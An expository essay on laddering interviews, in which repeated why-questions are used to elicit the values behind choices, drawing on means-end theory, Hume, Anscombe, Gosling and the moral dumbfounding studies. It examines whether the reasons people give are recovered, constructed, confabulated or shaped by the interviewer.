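# How repeated why-questions affect the reasons people give for their values

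## What a why-ladder is and what it is meant to find

Laddering is a way of interviewing people about what matters to them. The interviewer asks why a person prefers something, then why that reason is important, and keeps asking about each new answer until the person names a value or has nothing more to add. The chain of answers is a why-ladder. Psychologists began using the method in the 1960s to study how people see themselves and others. Market researchers adopted it around 1980 and wrote much of the practical guidance on it, and it has since spread to management, architecture and software design. *Means-End Chain theory* (2020) reviews the marketing theory behind laddering and covers 157 articles.

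Most people who use the method expect to find the values that lay behind a choice before the interview began. But people give their answers under steady questioning, and often they have never considered the matter before. Someone who says at the fifth question that she wants self-esteem may be reporting what guided her all along, or she may have just thought of it because she was asked for another reason.

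### Hinkle's interviews

In 1955 the American psychologist George Kelly proposed that people make sense of the world through "personal constructs", which are contrasts between two poles, such as tall and short, or reserved and emotional. Dennis Hinkle, his doctoral student at Ohio State University, is supposed to have told Kelly that he had never made clear what a construct was, and Kelly to have replied that Hinkle should work it out. In his 1965 dissertation, Hinkle argued that a construct gets its meaning from what it implies for the person and from what implies it. According to the Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology's *Hinkle's theory of construct implications*, he pointed out that the same word can have different implications in different settings. "Honest" probably means one thing among criminals and another among friends.

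To find the implications, Hinkle had each person compare herself with two people she knew, and repeated this until he had ten constructs. For each construct, he asked which pole she would rather have describe her, and then why. Her reason was a new construct, which also had a preferred pole. Korenini describes this cycle in *Conducting Consistent Laddering Interviews Using CLAD*: the person chooses a pole, is asked why, gives a new construct, and chooses again, until she can no longer answer. In one of Korenini's examples, a person prefers a wide area of expertise to a narrow one because it makes her not expendable, which in turn brings financial stability rather than insecurity.

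Both poles matter to the interviewer. One of Hinkle's clients preferred being reserved to being emotional, because a reserved person could be relaxed. Fransella (1999), in *laddering*, a message to fellow practitioners, recommends following such an answer with "whereas if you are emotional...?", since the interviewer would struggle to follow the client's thinking without knowing some of the opposites. She also insists on including "to you" in the question "why is that important to you?" Anyone can think of reasons why people in general might value reserve, and those reasons may have nothing to do with this client.

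The psychologists Bannister and Mair named the method in 1968. Ladders usually end in statements of value, according to *Laddering* in the Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology. Hinkle expected these upper rungs to resist change more than the lower ones.

### From people to products

Jonathan Gutman, a marketing scholar, applied the idea to shopping in 1982 in what he called means-end theory. He defined means as products or activities, and ends as "valued states of being such as happiness, security, and accomplishment" (quoted in Veludo-de-Oliveira, Ikeda and Campomar, 2006, *Discussing Laddering Application by the Means-End Chain Theory*). He assumed that values play a dominant part in directing choice, that people sort the many products that might serve their needs into classes, that every action has consequences, and that people learn which consequences go with which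 actions. A ladder in this theory therefore has three levels: the product's attributes, their consequences for the person who uses it, and the values those consequences serve. Later work split each level in two. Attributes can be concrete (price, weight) or abstract (style), consequences functional (ease of use) or psychological (status), and values instrumental (ambition) or terminal (peace).

*Means-End Relations* (van Rekom and Wierenga, 2002) reprints a ladder from an airline study that Gutman published with Thomas Reynolds in 1984. It has six elements: aircraft type, more space, physical comfort, get more done, accomplishment, self-esteem. With the questions put back, it runs roughly like this. A traveller says that the type of aircraft matters to him when he picks a flight. This is an attribute, something he could check before paying. It matters because some aircraft have more space,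 which one coder might file as an attribute, since it is still close to the product, and another as a consequence. Space matters because it gives physical comfort, which is a consequence because it describes his body rather than the cabin. Comfort matters because he gets more done, though another passenger might have said that it lets him sleep, and the ladder could easily have gone in a different direction. Getting more done gives him a sense of accomplishment, which feeds his self-esteem. Both are values, and neither refers to the aircraft.

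The six elements don't show whether the traveller had self-esteem in mind when he booked. That may not matter to an advertiser, whose campaign about roomy cabins and productive flights only has to appeal to him, but it is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know why he chose the flight. The ladder also depends on the assumption that comfort serves accomplishment and not the reverse, which van Rekom and Wierenga dispute.

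### The 1988 manual

The standard instructions come from Reynolds and Gutman (1988), *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*. The interviewer first asks the respondent to distinguish between products, usually in one of three ways. She can show three brands and ask how two of them are alike and different from the third, ask what makes the respondent's favourite brand better than the runner-up, or ask for a comparison in a particular occasion. In a study of convenience restaurants, plain comparisons produced distinctions such as hamburgers versus chicken, which led to nothing more personal. So the interviewers asked people when and with whom they ate at such places, and had them compare the restaurants again for that occasion, for example a mother stopping for lunch on the way home from shopping with her children.

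A respondent can typically offer ten to twelve distinctions. The interviewer selects some of them, using either her own judgement or the respondent's ratings of importance. For each one, she asks which side the respondent prefers, then starts asking why that is important.

There is less agreement about when to stop. In means-end theory the ladder is complete once it reaches a value, whereas Hinkle went on until the person had no answer. Reynolds and Gutman advise interviewers to leave a stalled ladder and perhaps come back to it later. In interviews of 60 to 75 minutes, they report getting two or three ladders from roughly three-quarters of respondents and no more than one from the rest. Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, plan to stop when the interviewer notices that the whys have reached an "end", which they say may be a goal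 rather than a value. *Advanced*, a help page for one laddering program, explains that the program stops after two levels because questions about values quickly become personal and software cannot spot a person's discomfort. The stopping rule can change what a person seems to want. With a two-level limit, the airline traveller would get only as far as physical comfort, so he would seem to care about legroom.

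After the interviews, the analysts read all the ladders, sort each element into attributes, consequences and values, and merge similar answers under codes broad enough to cover several people's answers. In the manual's worked example, about wine coolers (bottled mixes of wine and fruit juice), "not too drunk" and "don't say dumb things" both go under "avoid negatives of alcohol". The analysts then count how often each code leads to each other code and enter the counts in a table called the implication matrix. In the example, which uses hypothetical data from 67 ladders, carbonation leads to thirst-quenching four times directly and six times through another element. Finally, the analysts choose a cutoff, four links in the example, and draw the connections that meet it as a tree called the hierarchical value map, with attributes at the bottom and values at the top. The example's map has 23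 routes from an attribute to a value and accounts for 94.5 percent of all the links in the data.

The map describes a group, and Reynolds and Gutman say that a chain can appear on it even if no one person gave that ladder. The first chain they trace in their own example runs from carbonation through refreshing, thirst-quenching, reward and impressing others to belonging, but no ladder in their appendix that starts from carbonation reaches belonging. The four respondents who reached it through those steps started from "crisp". A reader could therefore wrongly conclude from the map that some drinkers in the sample wanted carbonation in order to belong.

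### When the respondent is stuck

Reynolds and Gutman expect respondents to run out of answers, often because they have never thought about the reason. Their manual has six techniques for getting such a person moving again, each with a transcript about wine coolers:

1. Return to a real occasion. A respondent who did not know why less alcohol was a benefit was asked about last weekend's party, and explained that people who get drunk and make fools of themselves lose their invitations. The ladder ended at belonging.
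2. Imagine that the thing is missing. Without a cooler, one man would drink light beer, keep drinking, fall asleep early and miss talking to his wife. The ladder ended at family life.
3. Ask why not the opposite, which the manual calls negative laddering. A respondent bought 12-ounce bottles "out of habit". Why not 16 ounces? The drink would get warm, some of it would go down the sink, and that would waste the family's money.
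4. Compare the present with the past. A respondent who just ordered coolers without thinking recalled drinking beer in college, and then said that a cooler looked more sophisticated in front of coworkers.
5. Ask about other people. A respondent drank coolers at friends' parties "just because they have them". Asked why the friends had them, the respondent guessed that they wanted to impress people, probably for the sake of their self-esteem.
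6. Stay silent, or repeat the answer back and ask for clarification. "No particular reason" for liking carbonation became, after a silence, that it was crisp and refreshing, and later that the drink was a reward for finishing a chore.

When a subject has become too sensitive, the interviewer can also turn the conversation into a role-play about a third person, come back to the subject later, or reveal something personal about herself. The personal fact is typically invented, and Reynolds and Gutman call this option the most dangerous.

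In several of these transcripts, the respondent gives one answer and then a different one under further questioning. Reynolds and Gutman take the later answer to be a "nonconscious" reason that the respondent has discovered. The transcripts fit that reading, but they fit equally well if the respondent thought of a plausible reason on the spot. Habit may have been the only reason for the 12-ounce bottles. The ladder from the friends' parties is odder still, because the summary lists "self-esteem" as its top value even though the respondent had been guessing about other people's motives.

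An interviewer who stays silent after a respondent says "no particular reason" also gives them cause to think that the answer was not good enough. Reynolds and Gutman tell interviewers to show no approval, disapproval or surprise, because respondents react to such cues. Veludo-de-Oliveira, Ikeda and Campomar, in *Laddering in the practice of marketing research*, add that some people answer so as to appear intelligent and respectable, or merely to meet the interviewer's expectations. Some practitioners avoid the word "why". *Dolphins, Volcanoes, and Insights* (QRCA Views, 2025) advises beginning questions with "what" or "how", because "why" can sound like a judgement on the respondent.

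### A ladder about honesty

The same questions work for a value as well as for a drink. Suppose an interviewer asks Anna why being honest with her friends is important to her, and then asks why each answer is important. Her answers form this ladder: I am honest with friends, so they can rely on me, so the friendships last, so I am not alone.

Whether these are her reasons depends on what "reason" means. An operative reason is a consideration that moved a person to choose or value something. A justifying reason is one she offers in support of the choice or value, whether or not it moved her. A foundational reason is one she holds for its own sake and does not base on any further reason.

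Last spring a friend showed Anna his business plan, and she told him that it would fail. Suppose she was moved by a horror of lying that her parents had drilled into her, and gave no thought to the future of the friendship. Then "they can rely on me" was not an operative reason that day. It is still a good justifying reason, since her friends can rely on her and that speaks for honesty. On another day, when a friend asks whether to take a job abroad, Anna may tell him the truth because she thinks of how he is relying on her, and then the same reason is both operative and justifying.

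The top rung, not being alone, is the natural candidate for a foundational reason, but Anna may have stopped there because the interviewer did. Perhaps she wants company because she falls into low moods without it, and one more why would have brought that out. She may also value honesty for its own sake, and be willing to tell her friends the truth even if she would lose all of them. In that case the foundational reason was at the bottom of the ladder, and each further question led her away from it. Laddering interviewers can easily miss this. When the man in the second transcript was asked why a satisfying drink mattered to him, he said "Because it is. I just enjoy it", and the interviewer treated the reply as a block to get past.

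### Recovered, constructed, confabulated or shaped by demand

Anna's last answer, that she is not alone, may be a recovered reason, which she already held and the question brought back to mind, or a constructed reason, which she formed while answering. It is confabulated if she sincerely gives it as an explanation of why she is honest, without realising that she has no good grounds for that explanation. It is shaped by demand if she changed her answer because of what she thought the interviewer wanted.

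More than one of these descriptions can fit the same answer because they concern different things. Recovery and construction concern when the reason arose, confabulation concerns the grounds for a claim Anna makes about herself, and demand concerns the interviewer's influence on her. Suppose the interviewer has nodded warmly at each more personal answer, and Anna senses that she is expected to say something deep. She has always feared loneliness, but only now connects that fear with honesty, and she sincerely concludes that it is why she has told her friends the truth all these years. She has recovered the fear and constructed its link to honesty. Her answer is confabulated as an account of her past conduct, and demand helped to produce it.

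Other combinations are possible. If Anna says "I'd never thought about it, but I suppose it keeps me from being alone", she has constructed a reason without confabulating, because she makes no claim about what moved her before. Or she may have told the loneliness story for years, so that it comes to her at once, without ever having had good grounds for it. If she knows the answer is untrue and gives it only to please the interviewer, demand has shaped it, but she has not confabulated.

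Researchers differ on what they expect to find. Reynolds and Gutman want interviewers to get below "surface reasons and rationalizations", but they also credit laddering with making respondents think critically about connections, which sounds more like constructing reasons than finding them. Määttä and colleagues hold that knowledge in qualitative research is constructed rather than discovered, yet they plan to treat the values at the top of their ladders as fairly stable drivers of what programmers do.

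Anna could say the same words in all of these cases, so a transcript is not enough to tell them apart. To show that she recovered a reason, a researcher would want a record from before the first why, such as a letter telling her sister that she is frank with friends because she dreads ending up alone. Without such a record, if a different opening question or slightly different wording leads her to a different last rung, it is more likely that she constructed the reason. Interviewing her again a month later would be of limited help, because she may remember what she said.

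Checking for confabulation means comparing Anna's explanation with what she does. If she is just as frank with a friend who is emigrating and whom she will never see again, the wish not to be alone is a poor explanation of her frankness with that friend. A single case proves little, since a habit formed for one reason can carry over to situations where the reason no longer applies. An explanation given without good grounds can also happen to be true. Better evidence would come from an experiment in which the researcher controls what influences people and finds that they give the same explanation whether or not the factor they cite influenced them.

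Demand is easier to test, though it requires a group of people. Researchers could assign half of them to an interviewer who seems interested in emotional needs and half to one who seems interested in practical benefits. If mainly the first half mention loneliness, the interviewers' apparent interests helped produce that answer.

Two measures devised by Hinkle could also test Anna's ladder. The implications grid asks a person whether a change on one construct would probably bring a change on each of the others. The resistance-to-change grid presents constructs two at a time and asks on which one the person would rather stay the same. If Anna would rather become lonely than dishonest with her friends, it is hard to argue that she values honesty only as a protection against loneliness. In Korenini's computer-assisted version of laddering, Anna would rate several friendships on each rung. If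 the friendships in which she is most honest were not the ones she expects to last, the program would flag the mismatch for the interviewer to ask about. A mismatch need not mean that her reason is false, because Korenini lists misunderstandings, badly defined labels and missing constructs among the possible causes. Consistent answers would not show that Anna had the reason before she was asked, because all these measures depend on what she says about herself.

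Reynolds and Gutman describe one method that depends on this less. Researchers compare the attributes, consequences and values that people mention with how they sort pairs of brands by preference, to find which of these best accounts for the preferences. People were not particularly good at recognising which consideration that was, or even whether it was an attribute, a consequence or a value. Reynolds and Gutman concluded that researchers should be suspicious of the self-ratings in consumer surveys. The finding is just as much a reason to be suspicious of Anna's answer when someone asks her why she is honest.

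## Where a chain of whys ends

Suppose every step in Anna's ladder, from honesty up to not being alone, is accurate. The interviewer could still ask why she minds being alone, and then ask about that answer too. According to an old philosophical argument, such questions must end in something a person values for itself. If the argument is right, Anna has a foundational reason, but it may not be the last one she gave.

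### The man who exercises

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, the philosopher David Hume imagines someone asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health. Asked why, he says that sickness is painful. If he is then asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason, because avoiding pain is an "ultimate end". He might also have said that he needs his health for his work, that he works for money, and that money is "the instrument of pleasure". Hume thinks it would be absurd to then ask why he wants pleasure.

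The argument behind the story has five steps:

1. If the man wants one thing only for the sake of another, he must want the other thing too. Exercise for the sake of health would be pointless to someone who did not care about health.
2. He wants that other thing either for itself or for the sake of something further.
3. The series of further things cannot go on for ever.
4. It cannot turn back on itself either, so that he wants each thing only for the sake of the others.
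5. So he wants at least one thing for itself.

Hume states the third step outright. He does not mention the fourth, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

He also concludes that reason cannot account for our ultimate ends and that they appeal to our feelings instead. This goes beyond the fifth step, because someone could accept that her reasons run out and still believe that she might be mistaken about what to value for its own sake.

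Although both versions of the man's answers end in pleasure or pain, Hume goes on to call virtue an end too, desirable "without fee and reward". On his view, then, Anna could have stopped at honesty. The two versions also give reason for caution about ladders, because the same man, asked about the same exercise, could truthfully end at avoiding pain or at pursuing pleasure, depending on whether he happened to think of illness or of his job.

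### "What do you want that for?"

In *Intention* (1957), the English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, roughly the sense that asks for the person's reason for acting. The question doesn't apply if the person didn't know they were doing the thing. It does apply if they answer "for no particular reason", although that answer doesn't always make sense, and there would be no intentional action if people never gave any other answer.

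In one of Anscombe's examples, a man asked why he is moving his arm up and down can answer that he is pumping water. Asked why he is pumping, he can answer that he is refilling a house's water supply, which he is doing to poison the people who live there. Answers like these often describe the same action in different words, according to the Routledge encyclopedia entry *Intention*, so the questions bring out an order among the descriptions. Anscombe insisted that this order was not a report of what had gone through the man's mind. A ladder could likewise correctly show how a person's aims depend on one another even if the person had never gone through them in sequence.

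After asking about an action, a questioner can ask what the person wants its result for. Anscombe held that the questions come to an end when the person gives a "desirability-characterisation", a description of what is good about the thing. *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes her claim that what is "required for our concept of 'wanting'" is that a person see the thing "under the aspect of some good". The philosopher J. C. Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, illustrates the idea with a farmer who is going to market to buy a Jersey cow. He wants the cow because any farm like his could do with one, and it would be silly to ask why he wants something he could do with.

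Anscombe did not think that all these chains end in the same place. She criticised Aristotle's proof that a man's actions have one final end because it moves from "every chain stops somewhere" to "there is somewhere that every chain stops". By the same reasoning, everyone would have the same mother because everyone has a mother. So a person may have many foundational reasons, and the traveller in the airline study could have chosen his flight for self-esteem and his breakfast because he likes eggs.

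Words such as "healthy" or "enjoyable" don't reliably mark the end of a chain. Gosling imagines that he loves lobster and that a friend persuades him that only healthy food is really enjoyable. He now asks for a nut cutlet and a fruit bar, and explains that they are healthy. Wanting something healthy makes sense, so nobody needs to ask further. But anyone who stopped there would take him for a hypochondriac, when his further reason is that he wants pleasure.

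In means-end theory, a ladder is complete once it reaches a value. The theory's list of values includes "self-esteem" and probably not "reliable", but an interviewer can't tell from the list what a particular person wants for its own sake. For example, one traveller may want self-esteem only because it helps him at work.

### Circles and endless chains

A chain of whys can go in a circle. A man might truthfully say that he keeps a car to get to work and works to pay for the car. If these were his only reasons, he could give up both the car and the job and lose nothing he cared about. If he would mind losing them, he must want something else from one of them; he may like driving, for example.

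Someone who believes a chain of whys can be circular could reply that he values the job, the car and the morning drive as a whole, though no part of it on its own. That is possible, but he would still be valuing something for itself, in this case a way of life. Laddering would probably miss this value because it doesn't fit on any single rung.

Gosling describes a different kind of circle. He imagines people who justify everything they do by two aims, preserving life and extending knowledge. Each aim can serve the other, but these people don't think that either needs the support. If someone asked what they wanted life for, they could truthfully say that it serves knowledge, but they would want to live anyway. Anna may likewise care about honesty and friendship each for itself, and also think that honesty keeps friendships going and that close friends make it easier to be honest. Which of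 the two is placed higher on her ladder would then depend on where the interviewer began.

An endless chain of operative reasons is hard to believe in. The man in the story went out to exercise on a particular morning, and only so many considerations can have moved him by then. Justifying reasons are less limited, because a quick-witted person may be able to defend each answer with another, and no rule of logic requires him to stop. So if a respondent never runs out of answers, he is more likely to be thinking of new ones than to have arrived with an endless supply.

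The argument still holds for the reasons that actually motivate people, but it doesn't identify which of those reasons is foundational. Asking why repeatedly, the usual way to look for that reason, can hide it.

### Asking why of something valued for itself

An interviewer who asks "Why is that important to you?" assumes that there is a further reason to give. That is reasonable when the subject is legroom. But if Anna values honesty for its own sake, the accurate reply is that she has no further reason, and to say so she has to decline the question. It is easier to name something good that honesty brings about, so she says that her friends can rely on her. This is true, but when the interviewer asks why that matters, the conversation moves from honesty to its effects.

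An analyst who read the finished ladder in the usual way would conclude that Anna is honest to protect herself from loneliness, but that could be false even if every one of her answers were true. The presupposition problem is that asking a person why she values something she values for itself encourages her to present it as a means to something else.

Gosling gives an example of how this happens. He is on holiday in a small town, looking for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. A companion asks what he wants breakfast for, which he has never considered. Thinking about it now, he finds that he does enjoy breakfast, and he supposes it is a good thing because it keeps you going through the morning. But neither answer is why he was looking for a restaurant. He calls them "only possible justifications of a practice I had never thought about before".

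He traces the trouble to people asking "what do you want that for?" with different interests. When a chess player moves a knight, a spectator may want to know the purpose of the move, which was to threaten the queen. A teacher may want to know whether the player has thought about how the threat fits into a strategy, and will keep asking to make him think. Someone who has noticed the player's fondness for knights may be asking what attracts him to them, and he could answer that he loves the slanting leap over the castle and imagines a man in armour.

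Anna could take a "why" to mean any of these questions. When she told her friend that his business plan would fail, her purpose may have been to save him money. If she considers how honesty fits into her life, she may mention the future of her friendships. She could be drawn to honesty because she finds evasion exhausting. None of these answers is wrong, but a ladder may start with one kind, continue with another, and connect them all with the same arrow. An interviewer who wants to know what moved her can end up, in Gosling's phrase, "provoking a justification".

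Some evidence suggests that people who call something wrong in itself will turn to consequences if a researcher asks for a further reason. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) had American students choose whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone or "inherently wrong" even if it harms nobody. The researchers asked the students who chose "inherently wrong" for a further reason, and 70.8 percent appealed to bad consequences for people in general.

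Royzman and colleagues concluded that few of these students believe in moral rules "all the way down". They may be right, because a person can consistently think that a rule does good overall and that breaking it is wrong even when nobody suffers. But the students were asked for another reason just after saying that breaking the rule could be wrong without causing harm. They had already given the rule itself as a reason, so consequences were the obvious thing to mention next. The result would likely be the same even if many of them cared about the rule for its own sake.

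It would be better to ask Anna whether she would still want to be honest with her friends if honesty did nothing for the friendships. She might be wrong about herself, but she could at least say yes without seeming unhelpful.

### Why people stop answering

At least four things could explain why the transcript ends at "so I am not alone". Anna may have reached a foundational value. She may have a further reason but lack the words for it. She may be tired of the questions, or the interviewer may have stopped asking them.

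The interviewer's stopping rule is the easiest to check, since it should be in the study's instructions. It would also help if transcripts always recorded whether the respondent or the interviewer ended the chain.

Fatigue is also fairly easy to detect in a group. Researchers can vary the order of the topics and see whether the ladders get shorter towards the end of the hour, whatever the topic. Royzman and colleagues speculate that some people in psychology interviews say "I don't know" because they want a monotonous conversation to end.

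A chain that ends because the person lacks the words is harder to deal with. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, cite studies in which people could not state a rational basis for many of their strong moral convictions. An interviewer might suggest a wording and see whether the person recognises it, but people will accept a reason that played no part in their decision. In an example from *Reasons or rationalizations*, by McHugh, McGann and colleagues, John suggests a swim to his friend Pat, who says no because changing, drying and washing are too much effort. John agrees, and adds that the place will be packed because there is a surfing competition on. Pat replies "Yeah exactly!", despite having already decided before John mentioned the competition.

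The remaining possibility is a foundational value, which can look very much like a habit. The man who wants breakfast has no answer when his companion asks what it is good for, and neither would someone who considered breakfast one of the great goods of life. Gosling thinks we could tell them apart because the question would surprise the man with the habit but scandalise the devotee. A more useful difference is that the devotee has thought about the value of breakfast and bases other decisions on it. He might turn down a job with early meetings, for example. If Anna bases decisions on honesty in the same way, such as by avoiding people she has to pretend with, it is more likely to be a foundational value than a habit.

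### Running out of reasons under challenge

Laddering interviewers don't usually argue with the respondent, but Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) did in *Moral dumbfounding*. They questioned about thirty students at the University of Virginia, using stories they had written to arouse disapproval without describing any harm. In the best-known one, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once while travelling in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In another, a woman who works in a pathology lab cooks and eats a piece of a donated corpse. For comparison, the students also discussed Heinz, a man who must decide whether to steal a drug for his dying wife, a case in which people can find plenty of arguments. In a task unrelated to morality, the experimenter dipped a sterilised cockroach in a glass of juice and invited the student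 to drink.

The interviewer played devil's advocate. If a student brought up inbreeding, he could point to the contraception. If she thought the pair would suffer emotionally, he could reply that in the story they didn't. He would also say that an act is not wrong just because it is disgusting. Many students gave up their reasons one by one without changing their verdict, and some finally said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding, "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons".

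At the start, 20 percent of the students thought what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32 percent did. Royzman and colleagues read the remaining 68 percent as the study's estimate of dumbfounding. That surely overstates how many people had no reasons, since it includes anyone who still disapproved and still had a reason. Haidt later used the study to argue that moral judgements come from quick feelings, with the reasoning added afterwards. The evidence was thin for such an influential finding. It came from this one small study, which was never peer-reviewed, as McHugh (2018) points out in *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*

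Royzman and colleagues suspected that the students had reasons all along but didn't believe the story. They had 24 students rate parts of it from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that Julie and Mark would keep their secret, but only 25 for the claim that the sex would not damage their relationship and 20 for the claim that it would have no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

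The researchers then ran their own version of the interview with 28 students. Of these, 21 disapproved of the act, and none changed their minds. They picked about two reasons each from a printed list before the devil's advocate spoke, and almost none afterwards. Fifteen of them agreed at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. By the original standards, most were dumbfounded. Yet at the end all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the experimenter pointed out the conflict to 17 of them, all agreed they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most explained that they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

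That is not surprising, because the experimenter had told them to bear in mind that no harm "has occurred or will occur". The result for the ten students who had appealed to a moral rule is more troubling for laddering. Their reason did not depend on whether anyone came to harm, but seven of them ended up saying that they had no strong reason. Someone who holds a foundational value may therefore disown it if the questioner seems to accept only reasons of another kind.

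In their last study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count the people who really had no reason. They surveyed 53 students over several weeks and kept only the 14 who believed both that the story was harmless and that harmless norm-breaking was acceptable. Four of the 14 had disapproved of Julie and Mark. In follow-up interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, one changed her principle, and one said he had only meant that society disapproves. The fourth admitted that his views conflicted and did not resolve the conflict. The researchers counted him as the only case of dumbfounding among the 53.

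McHugh's group in Ireland found higher rates. For *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), they repeated the interview with four stories, and people admitted having no reason 17 percent of the time. In two later computer versions, with no interviewer to impress, the rates were 20 and 16 percent. This makes it harder to attribute dumbfounding entirely to politeness or the pressure of a face-to-face argument.

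In their reply to Royzman, McHugh and colleagues argued that he had excluded too many participants. A student who says she doesn't believe the story is harmless may, like Pat with the surfing competition, be accepting a reason that didn't motivate her. They also noted that the follow-up interviews, in which a researcher confronted students with their inconsistencies, put pressure on them too. In their largest study, 502 people recruited online read the story and some counterarguments, and 88 chose the option "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason".

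How many of those 88 really had no reason depends on the test. Royzman's test ruled out anyone who accepted that the act was harmful or that norm-breaking is inherently wrong, which left only nine. McHugh and colleagues ruled people out only if they had also mentioned the reason in their own words and, if the reason was harm, applied it consistently to other risky activities, such as boxing. That left 69.

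The best evidence for the looser test comes from the 125 people who saw nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did. More than half, 66, had accepted one of the two principles that were supposed to explain why others condemned it, so accepting a principle isn't the same as judging by it. But the boxing question is a poor way to find out whether someone cares about harm. A person may think that boxers are free to risk a broken nose and still believe that sex between siblings would wreck a family. McHugh and colleagues allow that people may have narrower principles about harm than the one they tested. The nine people left under Royzman's test are just under 2 percent of the sample, about the same share as his one student in 53. The two groups' data are more alike than their conclusions, which differ mainly over who counts as having a reason.

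### What having no answer shows

The man in Hume's example cannot say why he hates pain, but nobody would call his hatred of pain baseless. If the regress argument is right, everyone has at least one value they can't give a further reason for, and a person who has reached it should have nothing more to say. But someone could also have nothing more to say because they picked up a taboo as a child and never thought about it, or because they have a good reason and have given up defending it. Being unable to answer therefore doesn't show whether a value is foundational or baseless.

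Researchers disagree about how to interpret the reply "It's just wrong." Björklund and colleagues treated such replies as unsupported declarations, a sign of dumbfounding. Royzman and colleagues took them as shorthand for moral rules, and found that the students who gave them were more likely to say, four weeks later, that breaking a moral norm is inherently wrong. On that view, these students reached the end of the chain with their first answer. In the study of 502 people, another 50 gave replies of this kind, and counting them as dumbfounded would raise the rate from 18 to 27 percent.

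An interviewer can test whether a value is foundational by checking whether it affects the person's judgments in other cases. If honesty is foundational for Anna, she should be reluctant to tell a friend a lie that would help the friendship, even if he would never discover it. She should feel some of the same reluctance with a stranger. If she disapproves of lying only in the one case the interviewer asked about, and stops once she notices that nothing else she believes supports her disapproval, then it probably didn't reflect a deeply held value.

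Even a value that passes these tests may be a bad one. Anscombe's example is a Nazi who thinks it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. He has said what he sees as good about it, so there is no point in asking what he wants it for, but his reasoning is still open to attack.

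## Whether the ladder is in the person or in the interview

Anyone who reads Anna's ladder as a report of her values assumes that honesty serves friendship but not the reverse. If her friendships also make it easier for her to be honest, the ladder doesn't show it, because the interviewer never asked about that.

Psychologists have two models that could explain her answers. In the first, a person has goals ranked from low to high, each serving the ones above it, and laddering reveals the ranking. In the second, she has a semantic network, a web of connected ideas, and can follow the link between honesty and friendship from either end. A ladder would then be one path through the web, and the question would determine its direction. Van Rekom and Wierenga observed that researchers using laddering had assumed the first model.

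### One direction at a time

Suppose a respondent thinks that A and B serve each other. She says that A matters because of B, and the interviewer asks why B matters. If she answers "because of A", the ladder can't record her answer because it leads back to where she started. The link from B to A can enter the data only if she mentions it in a different ladder.

Analysts can also remove circular reasons afterwards. Pieters, Baumgartner and Allen (1995), in *A means-end chain approach to consumer goal structures*, asked 51 American students why they would want to lose weight. The students wrote their reasons in rows of three boxes joined by arrows. If the third box repeated the first, the researchers deleted the third entry. A student who wrote "looking good", "self-esteem" and "looking good" again would therefore appear to believe only that looking good helps self-esteem.

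Pieters and colleagues thought their data supported the ranking model. They sorted the students' answers into twelve goals and gave each goal an abstractness score, which was the share of its links in which it was the end rather than the means. Getting slimmer scored 0.08 and happiness 0.89. When they ordered the goals by this score, far more links pointed up the order than down (158 against 34, calculated from their test statistic).

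Some of that imbalance was inevitable, because the researchers had used the same links to decide the order. Sorting alone would not produce such a large gap, but the form may have widened it. A goal in the first box of a row could only count as a means, and a goal in the last box only as an end. So "abstractness" partly measured how late in a row the students wrote a goal. They may have written happiness late because everything else serves it, or because it is the sort of word people use when asked why a third time.

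Reverse links still appeared. Van Rekom and Wierenga noticed that the weight-loss data contained almost as many links from self-esteem to physical appearance as in the other direction. In a study of recycling, they found avoiding landfills given as a reason for saving the environment, and the reverse. They argued that such cases must be common if they appear despite a method so biased against them. But these were group totals. One student may have wanted to look good in order to feel confident, and another to feel confident in order to look good, and each could have had a consistent hierarchy.

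### Asking the same person both ways

To settle this, van Rekom and Wierenga asked individuals about both directions. They began with ordinary laddering interviews, in which twenty Dutch students explained why they preferred some employers to others. They then took the eleven concepts the students had most often given as ends, such as "feel fine", "learn something", "perform properly" and "get far in your career".

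They then mailed a questionnaire to a thousand other students, and 136 completed the relevant part. It contained an implication matrix, with the eleven concepts listed down the side as means and along the top as ends. In each cell, the student marked whether the concept at the side was a means to the one at the top. The matrix had 110 cells, two for each of the 55 pairs of concepts. The students worked down one column at a time, so they judged the two directions of a pair at different times.

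If a student's values formed a strict hierarchy, she would accept at most one direction of each pair. Van Rekom and Wierenga called a pair "mutual" if she accepted both. To measure how far each student leaned towards mutual pairs, they used a parameter from research on social networks, ρ (rho). Let X<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if the student agrees that concept i is a means to concept j, and 0 if she doesn't. Then:

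exp(ρ) = [P(X<sub>ij</sub>=1 | X<sub>ji</sub>=1) / P(X<sub>ij</sub>=0 | X<sub>ji</sub>=1)] ÷ [P(X<sub>ij</sub>=1 | X<sub>ji</sub>=0) / P(X<sub>ij</sub>=0 | X<sub>ji</sub>=0)]

The first bracket gives the odds that she accepts a link when she has accepted its reverse, and the second gives the odds when she has rejected the reverse. If ρ is zero, her answers in the two directions are independent. She tends towards symmetry if ρ is positive and towards hierarchy if it is negative.

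The researchers could estimate ρ for 126 students, and the average was 1.20. On average, then, saying that A serves B multiplied the odds of saying that B serves A by about 3.3 (e^1.20). For a student with an otherwise even chance of accepting a link, accepting its reverse would raise that chance to about 77 percent. But the students varied a great deal. Seventy (56 percent) tended towards symmetry, 45 (36 percent) towards hierarchy, and 11 towards neither.

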